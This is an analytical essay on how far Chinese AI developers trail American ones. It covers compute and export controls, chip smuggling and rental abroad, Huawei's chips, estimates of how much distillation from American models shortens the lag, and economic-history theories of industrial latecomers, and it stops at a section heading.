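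Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was larger still. This comparison leaves out ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are much richer than the two start-ups, and it doesn't account for differences in price. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60 per cent more for compute than they would without export controls. It also cites public reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If American companies paid the price that Chinese companies would pay without the controls, they bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year.

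A country's total computing power matters less than how much one developer can use for one project. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the computing power of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, including what it rents abroad, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Many companies share that total. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each American technology giant has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

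Export controls are only one cause of the gap. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have less compute even in an open market. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the gap had not changed much over time but would probably widen, because American developers would soon have data centres with millions of chips each.

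### Buying chips and smuggling them

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier American export rules. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US started requiring export licences for it in April 2025. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began approving sales of a much better chip, the H200, case by case, on condition that the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

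By May the US government had allowed Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to buy a total of 272,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to licensing data that Eastland and Ford describe in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it had asked for.

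Few of these chips reached China. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect China's own chip industry. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months to October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It then halted all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had already approved.

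Chinese companies found a partial substitute in graphics cards normally used for games and design. 80,000 Hours reports that they bought more than a million Nvidia cards for AI work in 2026. These cards fall just under the limits in the export rules.

Smuggling brought in far more computing power than the H20 did. Epoch AI's median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers estimated the total in two ways. First they added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled them up to account for undiscovered smuggling. This gave about 530,000. Then they multiplied the number of illicit sellers in China by the likely sales of each one, which gave about 700,000.

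The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a quarter but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The method also depends on two cases, which account for about nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg found tens of thousands fewer chips in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres than the company had imported. Neither case proves how many chips ended up in China. The second method avoids this problem but relies on journalists' counts of sellers. Given these weaknesses, the wide range seems justified.

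Enforcement can make smuggling harder. After Malaysia started requiring permits for exports of AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some smuggled chips may now reach China by other routes.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can use chips without bringing them into China. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They carried the training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months.

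The business of renting chips to Chinese customers grew out of an ambiguity in US export rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly address data centres that kept the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies treated such rentals as legal, but that the department now claims the ban has covered them since 2023.

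The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the US government might have left cloud rental open to Chinese companies on purpose. Renting let the government see what those companies were doing, kept business with American providers, and gave Washington the option of threatening to cut off access later. Rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to IFP figures in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

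The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips will go to a data centre providing a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single site or to several linked ones, and that firms training models on a Chinese company's behalf count too. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US. Operators that were already renting out this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

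The limit still allows a modest training run, since DeepSeek could repeat its final run for V3 in about five months with 750 similar chips. A company could also divide small experiments among several unconnected data centres, but it could hardly train a model the size of Kimi K3 that way. If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight chips, as is common, the four engineers were using over three times as many chips as the new limit allows.

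The rule applies in Europe, where Moonshot has been looking for more computing power to rent. It doesn't cover data centres in the US, where the Commerce Department has few tools to restrict remote access, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Reuters reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times) that Zhipu AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only days, so it can't explain the original delay.

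Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers providers outside China. If it loses all foreign computing power, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. The company has already abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information.

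These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the worst delays would occur only if Moonshot found no other provider. But the sources agree that capacity inside China could not replace what the company would lose. Moonshot expects the loss to double its development cycle, so chips matter considerably even to a follower with good engineers.

### Chips made in China

Huawei makes the Ascend series, the leading Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. IFP puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of all American production. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, gives the underlying figures as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips from Huawei and about 6.89 million from the US.

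The main obstacle to making more AI chips in China is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms can't make enough of it, and the US has banned its sale to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that China has ample capacity to make the processors, so more memory could raise output quickly. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

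The table compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin, using specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit operations per second, in quadrillions | 2 | 35 to 50 | 17 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
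| Memory speed, per second | 4 TB | 19 to 22 TB | about 5 times |
| Speed of links to other chips, per second | 2 TB | 2.6 TB | 1.3 times |

Huawei's disadvantage is smallest in moving data and largest in raw calculation. Training takes a huge amount of calculation, while answering users' requests often depends more on memory speed. This may be one reason DeepSeek planned to run its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips after failing to train it on them in 2025. Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help, but the company still had to train the model on Nvidia hardware, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek is now trying again to reduce its dependence on Nvidia by converting its software to run on Huawei's system.

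TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected domestic suppliers to take nearly 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. China could still rely heavily on foreign chips, because that market may be small and Chinese firms also use chips they smuggle in or rent abroad. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips at the end of 2027.

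### Two American followers with plenty of money

xAI and Meta show what followers can do when no government stops them from buying chips. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, spent heavily on data centres and reached frontier scores about two years later. By the end of 2025 the company had roughly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China, or about a third of what was inside the whole country.

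xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size, according to Epoch AI. The company seems to have made up for weaker training methods by using more chips, which a Chinese start-up could not have afforded to do.

Meta started with more chips, money and experienced researchers, and it had its own base models. Llama 4 still disappointed many users in 2025, and Meta reportedly considered abandoning the largest version. It then hired heavily for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and released Muse Spark in April 2026. By late November, Meta's best model scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than any Chinese model. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has started to distil Meta's models, which suggests that Chinese engineers also rate them highly.

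The failure of Meta's Llama 4 shows that chips alone aren't enough to catch up. Meta later recovered, but it hired researchers and bought computing power at the same time, so outsiders can't separate their effects. Many of the new staff had worked for the leaders, so they may have brought better methods, better judgement about which experiments to run, or both.

xAI's present position is less clear. Tom's Hardware does not name it among the companies ahead of the Chinese developers in November. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which gained Cursor's engineers and coding data when it bought that company. For xAI, computing power may no longer be the main thing it lacks.

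### Buying data and practice tasks later

Leading laboratories pay specialist companies for expert-written examples and reinforcement learning environments. ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer the same material to more customers a few months later, at much lower prices. It illustrates the effect with two hypothetical laboratories that are identical except that one waits and pays an assumed 10% of the original price. The laboratory that waits gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else.

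Old training tasks may also be more useful to a follower than to the leader. The leader's newest model may solve last year's tasks every time and so learn nothing more from them under a method such as GRPO, while a follower's model still fails at some of them and can improve. But the follower has to wait until the tasks go on sale, which limits how much buying them can shorten its lag.

A follower also needs chips to train its models on these tasks, and cheap environments do not reduce the amount of compute required. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their compute on RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

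Chinese laboratories could pay experts in China to write new material. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the American developer Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of people who could do this, but suggests that Chinese laboratories probably prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. Zyphra also chooses distillation over paying experts. If leaders block distillation, we expect Chinese spending on human experts to rise.

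Access to data also differs between Chinese companies. Interconnected, a blog about technology and China, points out that the large internet companies can train on material from their own services, as Google does with YouTube. Independent laboratories have no such source and depend more on distillation. The blog also rejects the common belief that China has a general advantage in data.

Records of how people use a model are harder to buy. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that customers doing serious work reveal where American models fail, which helps developers improve them and attract more such customers. A follower can't get the same information from an environment built months earlier. But it can attract its own users with low prices, as the popularity of Chinese open models suggests.

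### Where researchers train and work

China has plenty of trained people. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work. Hindustan Times also reports that more than half of top researchers are of Chinese origin, judged by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference. Neither figure measures the share working in China, since many of these people work in the US.

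American AI companies pay researchers more than Chinese ones do. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, American pay is still about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that higher pay is partly why the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

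Followers hire people from leaders, but leaders also hire from followers and from universities, so movement between employers doesn't clearly favour the follower. Researchers returning to China could change that by bringing American laboratories' unpublished knowledge with them. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration's policies could drive Chinese researchers out of the US. Their departure would help China's developers even if those developers never outbid American ones for staff.

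Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only through talent, distillation and loopholes in the chip controls, and that a lack of compute holds them back. Anthropic has an interest in stricter controls, but the evidence on researchers' training and pay mostly supports its claim about talent. Adding good researchers also helps less when they have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

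### Does a shortage of chips make developers more efficient?

Some observers think export controls have partly backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is a standard example. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories focus their research on efficiency largely out of necessity. He pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores each weight in four bits instead of eight and so needs about half as many chips to hold its weights.

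Zhipu's GLM-5.4 may be a newer case of a chip shortage leading to a useful improvement. With GLM-5.5 delayed, the company released a redesigned version of an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said it performed as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. Independent tests would need to confirm this, and Zhipu might have made the same improvement with more chips.

Epoch AI adds that developers with little compute may take more risks. A failed experiment on a huge training run is very expensive, so the leaders have reason to stick to methods they trust. But Epoch AI doubts that this outweighs the leaders' ability to run more and larger experiments. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed the modern language model, the scaling laws and reasoning models. Gradient Flow similarly argues that chip shortages slow the testing and revising that produce much of a model's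 improvement.

A shortage of chips and good data can also push a company towards copying. A former ByteDance researcher, quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, said this shortage led some laboratories to distil Claude "just to be fast" instead of building their own infrastructure.

The AI Futures Project's estimate allows a rough test of the argument. If controls make compute 60 per cent more expensive, a company with a fixed budget can buy only about 63 per cent (1/1.6) as much. To come out ahead, it would have to become more than 1.6 times as efficient as it would have been without the shortage. Nobody has measured how much the shortage changes efficiency, and even a real gain may not narrow the gap if American developers adopt the published design too.

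RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model and still have too few to run experiments, train the next model and serve millions of users. R1 was therefore poor evidence that the controls had failed, and one late release from Zhipu is equally weak evidence that they have worked.

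## Estimates of how much of the followers' progress is borrowed

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models is the lag after their developers have copied whatever they could. Measuring how much they borrowed requires knowing how far behind they would be without copying, which nobody can observe. A ChinaTalk article of December 2026 expresses that lag as seven months plus X, where X is the time Chinese developers gain from American advances. It calls the gain "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Drafting includes copied methods, stolen secrets and training tasks bought late at a discount, as well as distillation.

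Published estimates of how much of the followers' progress is borrowed leave out what may be the biggest thing they borrowed, the idea of building language models. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. The estimates concern developers who have already decided to build language models, and most cover only distillation.

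### Working backwards from chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated a 16-fold gap in compute between the top American and Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk, it used the historical relationship between compute and capabilities to estimate that this gap alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. It then estimated, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with student models, that unauthorised distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

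A simple formula connects these numbers. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute multiplies by r every year. The leader was at the follower's level when it had 1/R of what it has now, so

lag in years = ln R / ln r.

With R = 16 and a lag of 13 months, the annual growth factor r is 16^(12/13), or about 13. Distillation's 6.5 months of progress would then help Chinese developers as much as a 13^(6.5/12)-fold, or roughly fourfold, increase in effective compute. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also likens distillation to having four times as many chips. This suggests that the formula is close to IFP's method, but it doesn't confirm the growth rate, because recovering half of the lead from a 16-fold gap gives a factor of 4 (the square root of 16) whatever r is.

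The table helps to judge whether 13-fold growth is plausible. It combines three of the earlier estimates of software progress with the assumption in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, that a leading laboratory's installed compute doubles every six months, i.e. quadruples every year. The last column subtracts the observed lag of seven months.

| Yearly software progress | Yearly growth of effective compute | Lead from a 16-fold compute gap | Left for copying to explain |
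|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (models up to 2023) | 12× | 13.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 6× (recent frontier models) | 24× | 10.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 40× | 9.0 months | 2.0 months |

IFP's result is close to the first row, which uses the oldest and slowest estimate of software progress. With Ho's best guess, copying would explain only about two months. The 60-fold rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would put the lead at about six months, less than the lag we observe. But that is a rate of catch-up progress, so it already includes some of the copying we are trying to measure.

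The estimated lag also depends on the compute ratio. The AI Futures Project starts from a fivefold American advantage in compute and expects China to be three to six months behind. At 13-fold growth, the formula gives a lag of 7.5 months for a fivefold gap and about 11 months for a tenfold gap.

Thirteen months may also be too short for a follower that copied nothing. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips has a sixteenth of its effective compute only if its algorithms and data are equally good. Chinese developers took many of their algorithms from American papers, so 13 months is the lag without distillation but with most other copying. If followers were half as efficient without that copying, R would be 32 and the lag about 16 months.

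ChinaTalk estimates that the lag without drafting would be 13 to 14 months, roughly the observed seven months plus IFP's 6.5. That seems low by the article's own reasoning. Its author believes that the true American lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American companies hold back their best models, and that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Those adjustments would bring the total to about 16 months.

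### Working forwards from distilled models

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho examines how much compute distillation saves. Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference: inventing better methods faster than the leaders do, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). Ho doubts that inventing or replicating methods favours the developer with less compute enough to matter much, and expects more from distillation.

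Ho compared the students trained on R1's outputs with ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on mathematics problems. The saving varies too much between the two tests to be a good guide to general ability, so Ho looked for models that perform well across many tests.

One was Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. For models of equal size, that means roughly a sixth of the training compute. But the Olmo team made improvements besides distillation, so Ho treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

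OpenAI's "mini" models are his other example. They run so fast that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the larger models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Ho admits that this measure makes the mini models look better than they are, because they do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those requiring a lot of factual knowledge. OpenAI also had complete access to its teacher models, unlike a Chinese company using Claude through false accounts.

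Followers can probably collect enough outputs from leaders' models to train on. Ho reports an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its student models. The size of the student model is a tighter limit. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad abilities.

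He tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it. If "severalfold" means three to six times, the formula with 13-fold growth implies that distillation recovers five to eight of about 11 months, leaving a lag of two and a half to five and a half months.

IFP's factor of 4 falls within that range. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because IFP and Ho both relied on the R1 students, which DeepSeek tested mostly on mathematics, science and programming. A roughly fourfold gain from distillation is a reasonable guess, but I would not be surprised if it were twofold or eightfold.

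### Could Chinese developers manage without distillation?

Zyphra's June 2026 essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that a cut-off would do Chinese laboratories little harm. According to the essay, distilled examples give a model a useful start, but the big gains come afterwards, from RL on the model's own attempts. Another model's answers are a hindrance at that stage, because RL works best on attempts by the model being trained. The hard part is building varied environments and scoring procedures that the model can't cheat, and developers have to do that themselves.

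A developer with no distilled examples could sample many answers from its own model, train on the best ones and repeat. The essay calls this "a bit inefficient in compute". That is a serious drawback for a developer short of chips, so losing access to distilled examples could delay Chinese laboratories by months even if RL produces most of their progress. Zhipu also borrowed at the RL stage, if Anthropic is right that it used Claude to write practice tasks.

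ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil rivals' models and, according to Hindustan Times, acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. His admission is rare direct evidence that distillation still matters, even for a rich company with its own data, but it doesn't show how many months distillation is worth.

The blog Interconnected expected a cut-off to hurt independent laboratories much more than the internet giants, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the giants distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of those giants, of the largest distillation campaign, so even companies with plenty of data are evidently tempted to copy.

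The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* goes much further than IFP or Ho, suggesting that Chinese developers have practically become distillation businesses. Its evidence is that their best models have trailed American ones by a steady few months since early 2025, a pattern it argues is better explained by a regular cycle of distilling and releasing than by independent innovation. But a steady lag is weak evidence of copying, because in the formula above, a follower that copies no outputs also has a constant lag as long as the compute ratio and the growth rate stay the same.

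The skills in which Chinese models do best are somewhat better evidence. ChinaTalk notes that they come closest to American models in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps, and that the largest reported campaigns targeted this skill. Copying would explain the match, but so would the fact that computers can check code automatically, which makes coding well suited to RL without a teacher.

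### If the leaders slow down or stop

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development by no more than their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

Amodei's argument assumes that each month the leaders pause shortens their lead by one month. That is right if followers don't depend on the leaders. A follower seven months behind would then catch up seven months after the leader stopped, and go on to overtake it. If IFP is right, the follower would take longer. It would need 13 months to reach the leader's level without distillation. It could still distil the leader's last model, so the actual time would be between 6.5 and 13 months, and after that the follower would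 have nothing better to learn from.

Gan models the same situation in more detail, using the Nelson-Phelps equation with the follower's own research added. In this model, that research speeds up as the follower gains compute and better models. Gan calls what the follower learns from the leader "diffusion". Gan chose the parameters so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project. With these numbers, diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

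The 81 per cent follows from these assumptions and does not measure how much China borrows. It also overstates how much the follower needs diffusion to catch up. With Gan's parameters but no diffusion, the follower would reach the halted leader in about 20 months instead of 12, because its own research keeps accelerating.

In this model, how quickly a follower catches up depends heavily on its chips. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. If both countries agree to pause but keep installing chips, a follower that secretly resumes after two years needs only 5.7 months to reach the leader's frozen level. The capability gap is the same as when the pause began, but the leader has less than half as much time to respond.

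Leaders could also slow down without stopping. ChinaTalk considers limits on their compute or on their use of AI to automate research, and concludes that these would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Suppose the American laboratories gave up three quarters of their compute. Their compute advantage would fall from 16 times to 4 times, and the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to 6.5. If distillation still recovered half of that lead, about three months would remain. If distillation still had the same effect as a fourfold increase in the followers' compute, the lead would vanish. The first result seems likelier, since a student model has less to learn from a teacher that is barely better. This calculation covers only a single cut, and a rule that held down the growth of the leaders' compute year after year would keep shrinking the lead.

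### If the leaders hold their models back

ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if leaders kept developing at full speed but tested new models for six months longer before releasing them. A follower that depended entirely on released models would also be delayed by six months, so the leaders' true lead would grow from 6.5 months to 12.5, while the gap between released models stayed at 6.5 months. A follower that copied nothing would be unaffected, so the true lead would stay at 6.5 months and the gap between released models would shrink to two weeks.

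IFP estimates that Chinese developers are between these extremes, and that their own compute would keep them within about 13 months of the leaders however long the leaders delayed releases. ChinaTalk similarly expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. It accepts that American companies would lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

The public might see Chinese models nearly match the best American models on sale, even while unreleased American models stayed far ahead. A government that looked only at published scores might then conclude that delaying release had been a mistake. Delays also don't stop followers from learning through theft, gossip or recruitment.

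### Autumn 2026 as a test

Chinese developers lost some of their access to American models and chips in autumn 2026, which looks like a chance to check these estimates. At the start of September the gap was small, according to a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model was three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, but that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued, open models would have taken the lead in about 11 months.

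By late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the index. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI had closed an exploit, discovered in August, that exposed their models' reasoning, and Anthropic had introduced its new defences against distillation. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI reported that testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. The US had also restricted chip rental abroad, American companies had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

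The timing suggests that the restrictions explain little of the wider gap so far. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, and a large training run takes months, so the models on sale that month were mostly trained under earlier conditions. Better American models and the revised index are more likely causes. Restrictions on chips and distillation should have more effect on models released in 2027.

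Even then, it will be hard to separate the effect of the chips from that of the data. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with both banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American laboratories. If so, a delay to Moonshot's next model could come from losing either one.

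The defences against distillation may also be incomplete. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers, some of whom sell their customers' prompts and Claude's replies as training data. It cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. In coding, customers can still see a model's edits and tests even when its reasoning is hidden.

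Comparisons between skills and companies could still help separate the causes. If hidden reasoning is what Chinese developers miss most, their models should fall further behind in mathematics than in coding. If the chip rule is the cause, Moonshot, which rents its training chips, should fall behind more than companies with large clusters of their own. ByteDance had already stopped distilling rivals' models, so better defences should barely affect it. If its lag grows as much as other companies', the cause is probably something other than distillation.

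## Industrial latecomers and stages of growth: where the comparison with AI fails

Most estimates of how much AI followers borrow from leaders rest on only two or three years of data. Economic historians have two centuries of latecomers to study, and some writers now apply the historians' theories to AI. Parts of those theories fit AI well, but others fit less well because they assume that technology changes slowly and that anyone with money can buy the latest machines.

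### Stages and shortcuts

Rostow (1960), in *The Five Stages-of-Growth*, sorted all societies into five categories:

1. In a *traditional society*, output per head has a ceiling because people don't apply modern science regularly.
2. During the *preconditions for take-off*, banks appear, transport improves and an effective national government forms, often after a more advanced society has intruded.
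3. In the *take-off*, which lasts a decade or two, investment may rise from about 5 per cent of national income to 10 per cent or more, and growth becomes normal.
4. In the *drive to maturity*, modern technology spreads from a few industries to most of the economy.
5. In the *age of high mass-consumption*, ordinary households buy cars and appliances.

Rostow called an economy mature once it could produce "not everything, but anything that it chooses to produce". He estimated that it took about 60 years to get from the start of take-off to maturity, though he didn't insist on the exact figure. He explained this interval by compound interest on capital and by three generations living with growth as the normal condition.

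His dates for past take-offs run from Britain after 1783 to Russia before 1914. He also thought China and India had taken off in the 1950s, which looks premature in China's case. Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, puts Chinese GDP per head at 5 per cent of the American level in 1950 and only 6 per cent in 1980.

Alexander Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, calls it half true that advanced countries show backward ones their future. Germany did follow England in a broad sense, but a backward country may develop quite differently because it is backward. Such a country can borrow from a large stock of existing inventions. Lin adds that it can adopt the newest techniques without resistance from people who use the old ones.

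A latecomer could also skip much of Rostow's second stage by finding substitutes for what it lacked. Fishlow (2003), in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*, considers this the central idea of Gerschenkron's work. In his account, British industry had accumulated its capital privately, while large banks supplied capital in Germany and the state supplied it in Russia, where banks were too weak. The more backward the country, the more coercive these institutions tended to be, and the more they favoured heavy industry over consumption.

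For a long time this was hard to test. *Gerschenkron's Theory of Economics Backwardness*, a set of lecture notes, points out that Gerschenkron never clearly defined backwardness. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking*, found that earlier studies had not put the claim about banks into a testable form. Suesse and Grigoriadis (2025), in *Financing late industrialisation*, have now tested the claim about the Russian state with data on individual factories and their distance from State Bank branches. Better access to the bank led to faster growth in revenue, mechanisation and labour productivity, and public credit mattered more where commercial banks were scarce.

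But most latecomers never caught up. The table gives GDP per head as a percentage of the American level, from Lin's data.

| Economy | 1950 | 1980 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 10 | 28 | 67 |
| South Korea | 9 | 22 | 63 |
| Japan | 20 | 72 | 73 |
| Germany | 41 | 76 | 67 |
| France | 54 | 79 | 71 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 22 |
| Argentina | 52 | 44 | 35 |
| Venezuela | 78 | 55 | 34 |

Between 1950 and 2008, only 28 of the economies with data for the whole period gained more than 10 percentage points on the United States. Japan, Germany and France gained quickly, then stalled at around three quarters of the American level or slipped back. The Nelson-Phelps equation predicts this kind of stall, although shorter working hours also lower the European figures.

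Many of the countries that failed had used Gerschenkron's remedies. Lin describes how governments after the Second World War directed capital into heavy industry, as the most backward European countries had done in the nineteenth century. The postwar efforts usually produced a burst of growth followed by stagnation and crises. Since all these countries could borrow the same foreign technology, something else must explain why so few succeeded.

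### What a latecomer needs in order to learn

Moses Abramovitz argued in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) that a country can grow fastest when it is behind in technology but has high *social capability*, meaning an educated population and institutions that can organise and finance large enterprises. He admitted that nobody knew quite how to measure social capability.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal applied a similar idea to companies in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined *absorptive capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. A firm's own research therefore helps it understand other people's work as well as develop new products. For the same reason, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later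 fail to notice what it most needs to copy.

If that is right, imitation should be costly, and Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found in 1981 that it was. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarises their results for 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation cost 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took 70 per cent as long. The costs included factories and marketing as well as research. Patents gave less protection than many people assume. They raised the cost of imitation by less than a fifth for 23 of 33 products, and competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years.

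AI has no single ratio between the cost of copying and the cost of the original. Alpaca cost less than $600 to make, and people liked its answers about as much as those of its teacher model, but nobody could rebuild the teacher for close to that amount.

The ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost in Mansfield's sample was also lower when more of the innovator's spending had gone on research, presumably because an imitator can skip some of it. AI followers don't seem to get the large savings this would predict, given that OpenAI spends most of its research compute on things other than final training runs. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend most of theirs that way too, so they evidently had to do a lot of searching themselves, as Cohen and Levinthal would have expected.

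### Samsung, Soviet computers and Chinese fighters

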